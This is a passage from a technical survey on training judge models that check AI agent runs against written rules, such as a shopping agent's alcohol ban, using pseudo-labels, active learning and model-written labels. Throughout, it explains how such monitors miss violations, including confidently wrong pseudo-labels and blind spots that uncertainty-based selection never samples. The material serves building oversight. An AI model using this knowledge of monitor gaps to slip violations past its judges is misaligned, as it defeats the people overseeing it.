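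A developer who starts without labels would first have to find the violations. If people label runs at random and 1% are violations, finding the 100 violations for a balanced set of 200 takes about 10,000 labels, and a balanced set of 2,000 takes about 100,000. The figure of "200 labels" therefore counts only the labels the classifier trained on. People would have to label many more runs unless they could find violations with fewer labels, such as by selecting suspicious runs to label.

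A balanced seed set also distorts the judge's confidence. Suppose the judge learned from equal numbers of safe runs and violations, and its probabilities are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a violation. In the unlabelled runs, safe ones outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so the odds fall to

$$\frac{19}{1}\times\frac{1}{99}\approx0.19$$

This is a probability of only 16%, so about five out of six runs with that score would be false alarms, even though the score passes FixMatch's usual threshold. At this prevalence, the judge's score would have to be about 0.9995 for the probability of a violation to reach 95%. The calculation assumes that the violations and safe runs in the seed set resemble those in the unlabelled pool, which is optimistic.

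Some extensions of FixMatch would make the distortion worse. Sohn and colleagues tried *distribution alignment*, which pushes the model's predictions towards the class proportions of the labelled set. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are equally common, this reduced the error rate from about 49% to 40%. But if the seed set is balanced and violations are rare, distribution alignment would push the judge towards flagging half of all runs. Developers would have to align the predictions with the true prevalence instead, which they can only estimate by labelling a random sample of runs.

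### From robot comparisons to individual users

Researchers had already used pseudo-labels for reward models, which score behaviour by how much people like it. In *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), a reward model for simulated robots compares two stretches of behaviour and predicts which one a person would prefer. If its confidence exceeds 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, it uses that prediction as a training label. SURF also crops both stretches to a shorter length, assuming that the preference stays the same.

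On a robot-arm window-opening task, an agent trained with SURF and 400 comparisons matched one trained with the true reward. Park and colleagues cite 2,500 comparisons for the same result without SURF's additions. A script with access to the true reward made all the comparisons, so the result doesn't show how much SURF saves when labellers make mistakes. Cropping is also better suited to walking or reaching, where nearby stretches of a trajectory look alike, than to a rule that one step can break.

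He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied pseudo-labels to language models. They trained a reward model on some of the labels in a large preference dataset, used it to label the rest, kept the labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, and repeated the process three times. They tested the model on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses.

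| Model | Share of labels used | Labels only | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

These are large gains, but the smaller share still amounts to 43,750 labels. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on too few labels could produce poor pseudo-labels and pass its errors on to later rounds. They expect the confidence threshold to limit this.

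A more recent method, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs far fewer labels. It learns what individual users prefer from a few comparisons by each user and a shared pool of unlabelled responses. The same response can get the pseudo-label "preferred" for one user and "rejected" for another, much as the same shopping run can be safe under one constraint and violate another.

Comparisons alone don't fix a threshold, which is why Safe-RLHF adds safe-or-unsafe labels. PerSPL has the further problem that scores can shift from one prompt to the next. Suppose a model gives two responses to one prompt scores of 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the worse response to the first prompt scores far above the better response to the second. Xu and colleagues add a penalty on the average score of each pair:

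$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{r^{+}+r^{-}}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $r^+$ is the score of the preferred response and $r^-$ is the score of the other. The penalty moves both pairs in the example towards 0.5 and −0.5, which makes scores comparable across prompts. PerSPL then fits a curve for each user that converts scores into probabilities, and keeps a pseudo-label only if the probability is high or low enough.

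The next table shows how often the model picked the response a user preferred, for users whose comparisons it trained on. The users in HelpSteer2 are simulated from human ratings, while those in Reddit TLDR are real people comparing summaries.

| Dataset and labels per user | Unlabelled pool | Labels only | + unlabelled, no penalty | + unlabelled, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 50 | 50,000 | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
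| Reddit TLDR, 100 | 149,632 | 69.5% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 | 149,632 | 69.0% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

Unlabelled data improved the model by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points with the penalty and made it worse by 4.4 to 6.5 points without it. For new users, who supplied 10 or 50 comparisons, the gain in these settings was at most 0.7 points. PerSPL starts from an existing reward model, which scored 67.0% on HelpSteer2 and 64.5% on Reddit TLDR without any of these labels. The budgets of 50 to 150 don't include the data used to train that model.

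The gain also depends on where the unlabelled data come from. In a separate test with 20% of the labels flipped, unlabelled responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they all came from other models. Similarly, unlabelled runs from a new version of an agent might help less than those from the version that produced the labelled runs.

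The penalty would not suit a judge that has to find rare violations. It centres every pair on zero, which makes sense if one response is good and the other bad. But at 1% prevalence, about 98% of random pairs contain two safe runs, and centring such a pair would push one of them towards being scored as a violation.

### A judge that confirms its own errors

High confidence doesn't protect a judge from errors that it makes confidently. Suppose the judge for the alcohol rule labels a pool of 10,000 runs, of which 100 are violations. It is confident about 8,020 of them:

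| Pseudo-label | Actually safe | Actually violations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7,960 | 40 |
| Violation | 0 | 20 |

Only 40 of the 8,020 pseudo-labels are wrong, an accuracy of 99.5%. But two thirds of the violations are labelled "safe", so a judge that learned these labels perfectly would have a recall of 33% on these runs.

The 40 missed violations probably have something in common. For example, they may all involve liqueur chocolates, which the judge misclassifies as ordinary sweets. Training the judge on them as safe makes it more confident that other liqueur chocolates are safe, so more such runs pass the threshold in the next round. Nothing in the loss counteracts this unless the labelled examples include liqueur chocolates.

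Developers need to know how many of the violations in the pool received the right label, and they can't determine that from the judge's confidence.

### Thresholds, calibration and stability

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. In the invented example, the developers could require more confidence for "safe" and less for "violation". Suppose this leaves 3,000 "safe" pseudo-labels, of which 5 are wrong, and 45 "violation" ones, of which 10 are wrong. The labels are still 99.5% accurate, but 35 of the 40 violations among them are now labelled correctly. The drawbacks are ten false alarms and the loss of 5,000 safe examples, which are probably not needed to train the judge.

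The evidence for adaptive thresholds is thin. MultiMatch, which uses them, scored 0.795 on WildGuard prompts with 200 labels, against 0.783 for FixMatch with the same rewriting. With 2,000 labels, the scores were 0.856 and 0.854. MultiMatch differs from FixMatch in other ways too, so the thresholds may not explain even this small lead. The seed set was also balanced, so the experiment did not test learning from a handful of violations.

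*Calibration* adjusts a model's probabilities so that they match how often it is right. If a judge gives a group of runs a 95% probability of violation, 95% of them should be violations. He and colleagues found that their smaller model was better calibrated after self-training, especially at high confidence. But their data consisted of pairs of responses in random order, and either could be the better one, so neither answer was rare. Calibrating a judge requires labelled runs with a realistic share of violations. It also makes the shortage of violations more visible, because few runs will have a true probability of 95% when only one in a hundred is a violation.

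Stability filters check whether the judge has given the same answer throughout training. After each pass through the data, MarginMatch measures how far the chosen class leads the next one. It averages these margins, optionally giving recent passes more weight, and drops pseudo-labels whose average is too low. This can remove lucky guesses, but it keeps mistakes the judge has made consistently, such as classing liqueur chocolates as sweets.

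In Dinută and colleagues' results, the filter made little difference for prompts. With rewritten copies, MarginMatch and FixMatch both scored 0.783 with 200 labels, and they scored 0.855 and 0.854 respectively with 2,000. On responses, MarginMatch scored lower than FixMatch with 200 labels (0.588 against 0.604). *TraPO* (2025), a method for training language models to reason, uses a related filter. It tracks how often the model solves each problem during training, and gives priority to unlabelled problems whose success rate changes in a similar way to that of labelled ones. This ties the filter to answers from outside the model, but an error that develops in the same way as correct answers could still get through.

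### The nearest test on recorded behaviour

A brief search found no experiment that used pseudo-labels or consistency training to train a judge of agent trajectories against written constraints. *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) used unlabelled robot trajectories to raise its result from 72.6% to 79.8% with 1% of the trajectories labelled, but its model learned which actions to take rather than how to judge whether a run had broken a rule.

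In the closest case, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto trained a model to decide from a short window of driving data whether a car needs emergency braking. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* describes a seed set of about a million windows labelled by people, 20% of which called for braking. The unlabelled windows came from everyday driving, where hazards are rare. A judge would face the same mismatch between its labelled seed set and unlabelled pool, but the braking model has one fixed task and takes no written constraint as input.

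The table shows results in simulation with 100 million unlabelled windows. The safety score measures how well the system avoids or softens collisions, and the comfort score falls when it brakes unnecessarily. Both have a maximum of 100.

| Method | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Labels only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Plain self-training | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Teacher and student | 62.4 | 81.7 |
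| Teacher and student, with corrections | 67.8 | 97.7 |

Plain self-training made the system safer but also made it brake unnecessarily more often. In the fourth method, a teacher network generates pseudo-labels for a student network, and training adjusts the teacher according to how well the student then does on the labelled windows. Because those windows contain so many hazards, the teacher can improve the student's results there while raising false alarms in ordinary traffic.

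The most useful correction for a judge is a check that doesn't depend on the network. A simple formula estimates the time until a collision. If the teacher is more than 90% confident that the car must brake, but the formula gives more than ten seconds, the student ignores the pseudo-label. Adding only this check raised the comfort score from 81.7 to 96.4 and the safety score from 62.4 to 63.3. For the $200 rule, a program that adds up the basket could similarly reject a "violation" label when the total is $90. Many written constraints can't be checked by such a calculation, so developers would need another source of labels, such as a larger model.

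Wang and colleagues also removed the labels from about 70,000 windows that a first model had classified wrongly, because people often disagree about borderline cases, and used these windows as unlabelled data. This alone raised the comfort score to 95.9 and the safety score to 64.7. Removing labels this way would be riskier for a judge with few labels, because the examples it gets wrong may be the unusual violations that people spent the most time finding.

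The final model used a billion unlabelled windows and ran in hundreds of thousands of cars. During the first 10 million kilometres, it recorded its decisions without controlling the brakes, and experts reviewed every event in which it would have braked. They judged more than 100 decisions correct for each false one. This is strong evidence of high precision on real data, although it comes from the company itself. The review covered only the events the model flagged, so it gives no estimate of recall.

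## Choosing which trajectories people label

The methods so far start from a fixed set of labelled runs. But people can label only a small fraction of what an agent produces, and some labels improve a judge much more than others. A judge for the alcohol rule gains almost nothing from a fiftieth labelled run in which the shopping agent buys only vegetables, but the first run with alcohol-free wine may correct a mistake. *Active learning* uses the model or a selection rule to choose which examples people label next.

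### The loop and its scores

Active learning usually works in rounds:

1. Developers train the judge on the runs that people have labelled so far.
2. A program gives every unlabelled run a score for how much its label is likely to help.
3. People label the runs with the highest scores.
4. The developers add these labels to the training set and start again, until the budget is spent or the judge stops improving.

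Methods differ mainly in how they score unlabelled runs. Suppose developers train four judges for the alcohol rule on the same labels but with different random starting weights. This group is called an *ensemble*. The table shows each judge's probability of a violation for four unlabelled runs, and three scores calculated from these probabilities.

| What the agent buys | Four judges' probabilities | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Information gain |
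|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "gift box" with no list of contents | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Alcohol-free wine | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rioja | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Liqueur chocolates | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

*Uncertainty* is the entropy of the average probability, $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. This score needs only one judge. However, the gift box scores as high as the alcohol-free wine, even though an annotator would also have to guess about the box because the record doesn't show what is in it.

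*Disagreement* is the spread of the four probabilities, measured here by their standard deviation. It selects the alcohol-free wine case, where two judges must be wrong and a label would show which two.

*Expected information gain* measures how much a label should reduce the doubt about which judge is right. For $M$ judges with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$, it is

$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

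The first term is the group's uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty of its members. For the gift box, both are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the alcohol-free wine, the group's uncertainty is 1 bit but each judge's is 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

*Novelty* does not use the probabilities. It measures how much each run differs from those people have already labelled. If none of those contained sweets made with alcohol, novelty could select the run with the liqueur chocolates. The other three scores would not select it, because all four judges are confident that the run is safe.

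### Searching for violations

When the main problem is that the labelled data contain too few violations, developers can have people label the runs the judge is most likely to flag, instead of the ones it is unsure about.

If 1% of runs are violations, about 11% of the flags would be correct for the invented judge from the first section, which has a recall of 80% and flags 60 of 950 safe runs. To find 50 violations, people would need to label about 440 flagged runs or 5,000 random ones. At 20 minutes per run, labelling the flagged runs would take about 150 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for the random ones.

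This way, people label far fewer trajectories to build a balanced seed set, but all 50 violations are of kinds the judge can already detect. The judge therefore learns little from them about the 20% of violations it misses.

### How much one comparison reveals

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies classical statistical methods for choosing informative measurements to reward models that learn from comparisons between chatbot responses. It treats the last layer of the network as a linear model, so each response's score is a weighted sum of its features $\Phi$. The difference between two responses' scores determines the probability $p$ that people prefer the first.

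*Fisher information* measures how precisely a set of labels determines the weights. For comparisons $i=1,2,\dots$ it is

$$\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^{\top}$$

With a single feature, each comparison contributes $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in that feature. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the outcome is a toss-up and 0.0475 when the model gives one side a probability of 0.95. The more predictable comparison can still contribute more, because its squared difference can be larger. The table assumes that the feature has a weight of 1.

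| Difference in the feature | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

A comparison is most informative about the weight when the difference between the two responses is about 2.4. If the responses are identical, the choice is a toss-up and reveals nothing about the weight, while a very large difference adds little because the answer is almost certain in advance.

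For a judge that learns from yes-or-no verdicts, the formula has the same form, with the run's own features in place of the difference.

When people label a batch, each item should also add information that the others don't. If the 50 most uncertain runs all contain alcohol-free wine, the last 40 labels will mostly repeat the first 10. Shen and colleagues avoid this by looking for the batch with the largest determinant of $\mathcal I$, called a *D-optimal design*. Suppose there are two features. Two comparisons between runs that differ only in the first feature give a determinant of 0, because they leave the second weight unknown. Replacing one of them with a comparison between runs that differ only in the second feature makes the determinant positive. Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so the method uses an approximation that scores each pair separately.

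The formula needs $p$, which depends on the weights that the labels are supposed to determine. Shen and colleagues use the current model's estimate of $p$, so the selection is only as good as that model's features and probabilities.

### Two tests against random choice

Random choice is the natural baseline because it takes almost no computation and can't introduce a systematic bias. Shen and colleagues compared it with seven selection methods, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets of chatbot responses. In each round, the methods selected between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates. The trained reward model then ranked 500 responses to each test prompt.

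The two D-optimal methods gave the best rankings and the most stable training. One of them also accounts for the information in earlier labels. Both did better with small batches, which let the model update more often. Small batches are practical when retraining takes minutes and labelling takes hours. Selecting by uncertainty worked less well. In a two-dimensional example, the pairs it chose looked much like random ones.

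These results are learning curves, so they don't translate directly into a number of labels saved. Existing reward models also supplied the labels in place of human annotators. Unlike people, these models do not tire, and they label every pair, including pairs that people would find impossible to compare.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) gives less support to selection. Zhou and Biyik trained reward models for simulated robots on 12 tasks. They started with eight comparisons and added 60 more from a pool of 150,000, choosing them either by information gain or at random. A program made the comparisons and got between 5% and 15% of them wrong.

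Calculating information gain requires several plausible reward models. Training many networks is slow, so Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, trains one network briefly and finds 200 directions in which its weights tend to change. It maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions along these directions and updates it after each label. Each position drawn from the distribution gives a complete network, so the method can produce 100 networks with little computation.

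Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of getting several models. An ensemble trains five networks separately. Dropout switches off random parts of one network. The Laplace method fits a bell curve around the trained weights, and the last-layer method samples many versions of the final layer. For each method, the table shows how much selection sped up the model's learning to predict unseen comparisons.

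| Method | Selected minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selecting comparisons clearly helped the ensemble, but Zhou and Biyik conclude that PreferenceEKF did about equally well with random ones. With selection, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05. The averages imply that PreferenceEKF with random comparisons beat the ensemble with selected ones by about 0.04, so in this experiment, switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF helped more than selecting comparisons for the ensemble.

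The choice of score mattered too. When Zhou and Biyik selected comparisons by disagreement or uncertainty instead of information gain, the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and the last-layer method, did no better than with random comparisons. A developer who picks the most uncertain runs, the easiest form of active learning to implement, should therefore check that it helps.

### Selecting runs while the agent is learning

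When an agent learns from the judge's verdicts, the pool of runs changes as it trains. An untrained robot falls over near its starting point, but after training it crosses the room and meets obstacles that no earlier run contained. Labels from early in training may be little help in judging what the agent does later.

RLSF, which spreads verdicts on whole runs over their steps, deals with this by selecting novel runs. After each round of training, Chirra and colleagues have the evaluator label every run that contains at least $e$ states not found in any labelled run, where $e$ is a setting. They expect the cost model to make most of its mistakes in unfamiliar states, and when they checked, it was less accurate on novel runs than on others.

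Robots almost never return to exactly the same position and speed, so a literal comparison would make every state new. Chirra and colleagues therefore group similar states with a technique called SimHash. It multiplies the list of numbers $s$ that describes a state by a matrix $A$ of random numbers and keeps only the signs:

$$\phi(s)=\operatorname{sgn}(As)$$

For example, if a state has two numbers and the matrix has the rows (1, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (0.3, 0.8), multiplying the matrix by the state (0.9, 0.2) gives 0.70, −0.25 and 0.43. The signs of these results are the state's code, + − +. The nearby state (0.8, 0.3) has the same code, while (0.1, 0.9) has the code − + +. A table counts how often each code has appeared in labelled runs, and a state is novel if its code has a count of zero.

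The printed pseudocode for RLSF reverses this test by selecting runs with $e$ states whose count is *above* zero. All counts start at zero, so a program that followed the pseudocode would never select any run to label, and the counts would never change. The version described in the paper's text works.

The developer sets the label budget indirectly by choosing the number of rows in $A$, which determines how fine the groups are. With 10 rows there are at most 1,024 codes, so people soon stop getting runs to label. With 50 rows there are about a quadrillion, so nearly every run may count as novel. In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, RLSF used between 647 and 7,892 labelled runs, depending on the task. It used 4,170 for the walking robot Walker2d, but 15,227 when Low and colleagues ran it on a version of that task with a different cost limit and different labels.

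SimHash gives two lists of numbers the same code when one is a positive multiple of the other. If a shopping state contained only the total price and the number of items, a basket with two items totalling $100 would have the same code as one with six items totalling $300. People might then never label the run that breaks a $200 spending limit. A developer could prevent this by adding a constant to the list or by choosing features that suit the rule.

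The saving is smaller than the difference between the paper's totals. RLSF used on the order of a thousand labelled runs, compared with about ten thousand for the two rival methods that also had to learn the costs. But Chirra and colleagues gave those two methods a label for every run to give them an advantage, and did not test how few labels the methods needed.

A second experiment is more informative because it changed only how trajectories were selected for labelling. RLSF with novelty used about 1,950 labels, while the other selection rules had a budget of 2,000. Uncertainty did better than random choice, and asking for most labels early did better than spreading them evenly, but novelty beat every combination of these rules and schedules. Its advantage over the early schedules suggests that novelty does more than shift labels to the start of training. The result is an average over only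 three training runs.

### The uncertainty rule in TraCeS

TraCeS, which learns from whether a run has broken a rule by a given point, selects runs by uncertainty. Its estimator predicts a range of plausible costs for each step instead of a single value. Low and colleagues add up the predicted costs for the whole run and divide the standard deviation of the total by its mean:

$$\text{CV}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \operatorname{Var}[\tilde C_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb E[\tilde C_t]}$$

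Here $\tilde C_t$ is the predicted cost of step $t$, and people label the runs with the highest scores. Suppose two runs both have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the expected total is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their scores are 0.25 and 1, so people label the second run before the first. The estimate suggests that the first run is bad, while the second could be harmless or a violation.

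Dividing by the mean tends to favour short runs. If a run has $T$ steps with similar costs and uncertainty, the standard deviation grows with $\sqrt T$ and the mean grows with $T$, so the score falls as the run gets longer. This matters little when all runs have about the same length, as in most simulated tasks, but it would matter for shopping runs of 10 to 100 steps. RLSF's rule tends to favour long runs, because they have more chances to reach $e$ new states.

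Low and colleagues tested the rule by training agents with 1,000 labelled runs, chosen either by the score or at random. The cost limit was 25. The table shows five of the twelve tasks.

| Task | Cost, random / selected | Reward, random / selected |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 31.1 / 18.0 | 1,293 / 1,426 |
| BallRun | 30.8 / 24.3 | 402 / 414 |
| Walker2d | 18.9 / 22.6 | 1,361 / 1,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 / 21.3 | 2,152 / 2,086 |
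| PointCircle2 | 17.0 / 22.1 | 40.8 / 39.5 |

The mean cost stayed below the limit on all twelve tasks when people labelled selected trajectories, and on all but Hopper and BallRun when the trajectories were chosen at random. Selection also gave a higher reward on ten tasks, though often by less than the variation between training runs. Random choice gave a lower cost on five tasks.

On Hopper and BallRun, early runs can contain large violations within a short time, and Low and colleagues think this makes the choice of runs to label more important. On the other tasks, they think random runs were already informative enough. That fits the results, but it means a developer can't easily tell in advance whether selecting runs will help. Even the Hopper result is uncertain, because the cost with randomly chosen runs had a standard deviation of 22.7 across training runs.

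### Google's clickbait experiment

The largest reported saving comes from advertising. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google trains language models to recognise ads that violate its policies. Ads are much shorter than trajectories, but in both tasks the rules are written in ordinary language, the rules change, and violations are rare. For example, fewer than 1% of ads in Google's traffic are clickbait.

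The method looks for pairs of similar ads that a model classifies differently:

1. A language model that has had no training for the task receives a description of clickbait and labels a large set of ads.
2. A program groups the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ads, and does the same separately for those labelled "benign".
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the program finds the ads that are closest together but have opposite labels.
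4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, pairs that cover more of the range of ads get priority.
5. The developers use a random part of the expert labels to train the model and the rest to test it, then repeat the process with the improved model.

They stop when the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or when it no longer improves.

For the shopping agent, such a pair might be a run with alcohol-free wine that the model flags and a run with cooking wine that it passes. At least one of the two labels could easily be wrong, and the experts' answers show where the boundary is. Measuring the similarity of whole runs would be difficult. An embedding model may produce almost identical embeddings for two 100-step runs from the same shop even if one contains a bottle of gin, so the closest pairs might have little to do with the rule.

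Krause and Chang trained two small models, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, on a simpler and a harder task. They compared training on the selected expert labels with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Agreement with experts | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
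| Larger model, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved a great deal and agreed with the experts almost as much as the crowd workers did. The smaller model's performance hardly changed, but it needed only a few hundred labels instead of 100,000. None of the models agreed with the experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with each other.

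### What the "10,000x" counts

The experiments used 450 training examples for the simpler task and 250 for the harder one, which are about 220 and 400 times fewer than 100,000. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production. Krause and Chang give no measurements for those models.

The reduction is smaller still when every label is counted. Testing took about 250 more examples for the simpler task and 150 for the harder one. Two experts rated each example, so the totals are roughly 1,400 human verdicts for the simpler task and 800 for the harder one. These are still about 70 and 125 times smaller than 100,000, but an expert's verdict probably costs more than a crowd worker's.

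The experiment also changed three things at once. A selection rule chose the examples, experts replaced crowd workers, and the share of violations rose from about 5% to about 40%. The better labels could account for much of the improvement, since the crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.41 on the harder task. Krause and Chang say the gains require very accurate labels, with a kappa above about 0.8 between annotators.

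The higher share of violations is partly a benefit of selection. A random sample of 450 ads with 5% violations would contain about 22 violations, whereas the selected set contained about 180. But developers could get a similar balance more simply by having experts label equal numbers of ads that the first model flagged and passed. To isolate the effect of selecting the nearest pairs, the experiment would need one group of models trained on expert labels for ads chosen by this simpler method, and another trained on expert labels for random ads.

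Kappa was also measured on the selected ads, which are unusually hard to classify, so it may not reflect how the models do on ordinary ones. The study is good evidence that a few hundred careful labels can replace a large, noisy dataset, but much weaker evidence that this way of selecting them is responsible.

### When to call an expert

Developers sometimes have to decide whether to have a person label each run as it arrives, rather than choosing runs from a pool. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*. For each item, a classifier either gets the correct label from an expert for a fee or guesses, and it gets no feedback on its guesses. A deployed judge is in a similar position, because people rarely check the runs it passes.

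The performance measure is *regret*, the total shortfall compared with a system that could consult the expert without penalty. If a correct guess scores 1, an expert call scores 0 and a wrong guess scores −9, each call adds 1 to the regret and each wrong guess adds 10.

Their Conservative Hull-based Classifier guesses only if an item lies among labelled items of a single class. For the $200 rule, suppose the basket total is the only feature, and the expert has labelled runs at $90 and $150 as safe and runs at $230 and $300 as violations. A run at $120 lies between two safe ones, so the classifier passes it. A run at $190 lies in the gap between the classes, so the classifier calls the expert. If the expert labels it safe, the gap shrinks to $190–$230.

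After $t$ runs, the chance that the next one falls in the gap is roughly proportional to $1/t$. The expected number of calls therefore grows like $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T$, which is approximately the logarithm of the number of runs $T$. A million runs therefore require only about twice as many calls as a thousand. Réveillard and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better with one feature.

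The result is much weaker for text. With $d$ features, the bound on regret grows like $(\log T)^d$, and the number of runs the method needs is at least exponential in $d$. That is about 22,000 runs for 10 features and 485 million for 20, and a text embedding usually has hundreds of features. For fewer runs, Réveillard and colleagues propose a classifier that compares each item with the centre of each class. If the items in each class cluster around one point, its regret grows like $N\log N$, where $N$ is the number of classes, and doesn't depend on the number of runs. They also describe a compromise between the two methods, with a setting that makes the classifier guess more often, and test the approach on question-answering datasets.

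In making these guesses, the hull method assumes that any run between two safe runs is also safe. That is true of the $200 limit, but the embedding of a run with liqueur chocolates could easily lie between those of runs with plain chocolates and runs with lemonade. The classifier would then pass that run without asking the expert, and no feedback would reveal the mistake.

### Violations that the scores never select

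A judge's mistakes are hardest to find when it is confident. In the invented pool of 10,000 runs from the previous section, the judge confidently passed 8,000 runs, including 40 violations involving liqueur chocolates. Selecting by uncertainty would choose none of those 8,000 runs, so people would never label the 40 violations. An ensemble helps only if its members disagree, and judges trained on the same labels often share a gap. Further rounds of labelling don't correct this, because the newly labelled runs contain no liqueur chocolates either.

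Selecting for novelty would catch these runs if the state description included the product and no labelled run had contained that product. But it could miss violations made up of familiar steps. If some labelled runs add a cake at the beginning and others add one near the end, a run that does both may contain no new state unless the description counts the cakes. Novelty and uncertainty therefore miss different violations, which is a reason to combine them.

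Another safeguard is to choose part of each batch at random, but the chance of finding a rare mistake this way is fairly low. If people label 100 of the 8,000 runs that the judge confidently passed, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 40 violations. For a 95% chance, they need to label about 600, which takes 200 hours at 20 minutes each. Finding one violation can be enough, though, because a text search for "liqueur" would then find most of the rest.

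Outliers cause the opposite problem, because they get high scores without teaching the judge much. A run in which the website crashed, or in which half the pages were in another language, may score high on both novelty and uncertainty. People would then spend time labelling it, although few future runs will resemble it. Google's method partly avoids this by requiring every selected ad to have a close neighbour with the opposite label. But a rare violation is often an outlier too, so a rule that excludes unusual runs may exclude the examples developers most need.

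Selected runs can also take longer to label. Suppose a random run takes 20 minutes and an uncertain one takes 30 because the annotator has to consult the guidelines. Annotators could then label only 200 selected runs in the time they would need for 300 random ones, so each selected label would have to be worth more than 1.5 random ones for the method to save work. Most of these experiments report the number of labelled runs, which doesn't show whether the method meets that threshold.

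These limits favour using the selection rule to choose most of the runs that people label and choosing the rest at random. The right proportions depend on how rare and varied the violations are. The randomly chosen runs can also serve as the sample developers need to estimate prevalence.

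## Trajectories and labels written by models

Even a good selection rule leaves people with runs to read. Developers can avoid much of this reading by using *machine labels*, which are verdicts from another model, usually a larger one with the constraint in its prompt. That model is the *teacher*, and the judge that learns from its labels is the *student*. Unlike pseudo-labels, machine labels can add knowledge that the judge lacks.

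Models can also write the rules and even the runs. This removes more human work but makes it harder to tell whether the runs resemble those of real agents and whether the rules resemble the ones people care about.

### From 733 recorded runs to 59,997 labelled pairs

The 4-billion-parameter judge of Wen and colleagues learned mostly from machine labels. Their dataset, PolicyGuardBench, pairs runs of a web agent with written rules. They built it in five steps:

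1. They took 733 recorded runs on shopping, shop administration, Reddit, GitLab and map sites. A program turned each run into a plain list of steps, such as "Click link 'My Account'" and "Scroll page".
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each run with its outcome and drafted two or three rules. People filtered and refined the drafts, which left 2,195 rules. One of them is "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step".
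3. A program matched the rules with runs from the same site, using embeddings, keywords and a language model's scores. It also added rules that a run clearly didn't break. From more than 314,000 pairs, Wen and colleagues selected a balanced set of 59,997.
4. People labelled a sample of pairs to settle the guidelines.
5. The open model gpt-oss-120B imitated these labels on the remaining pairs and gave a confidence score for each. If its confidence was low or its answers were inconsistent, the pair went to a person.

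Each run appears in 82 pairs on average. Even if a person needed only one minute per pair after reading the run, labelling the whole dataset by hand would take 1,000 hours.

The actual saving in human labels is unclear because Wen and colleagues don't report how many pairs people labelled in the last two steps. If people labelled one pair in ten, that alone would be 6,000 human labels.

To check the dataset's labels, people relabelled 287 pairs. Their verdicts matched the dataset's on 89.8% of them, with a margin of error of a few percentage points. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8 if violations were equally common in both sets of labels. Most disagreements involved ambiguous rules or runs that required knowledge of the site to judge.

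The rules are a bigger concern. GPT-4o derived them from the recorded clicks, so many cover details of the interface, such as when the agent may scroll, while a shop owner is more likely to care about what the agent buys. When Wen and colleagues inspected 100 of their judge's errors, common causes included overlooking bans on scrolling and confusing clicking on a text box with typing in it.

### How well the trained judge does

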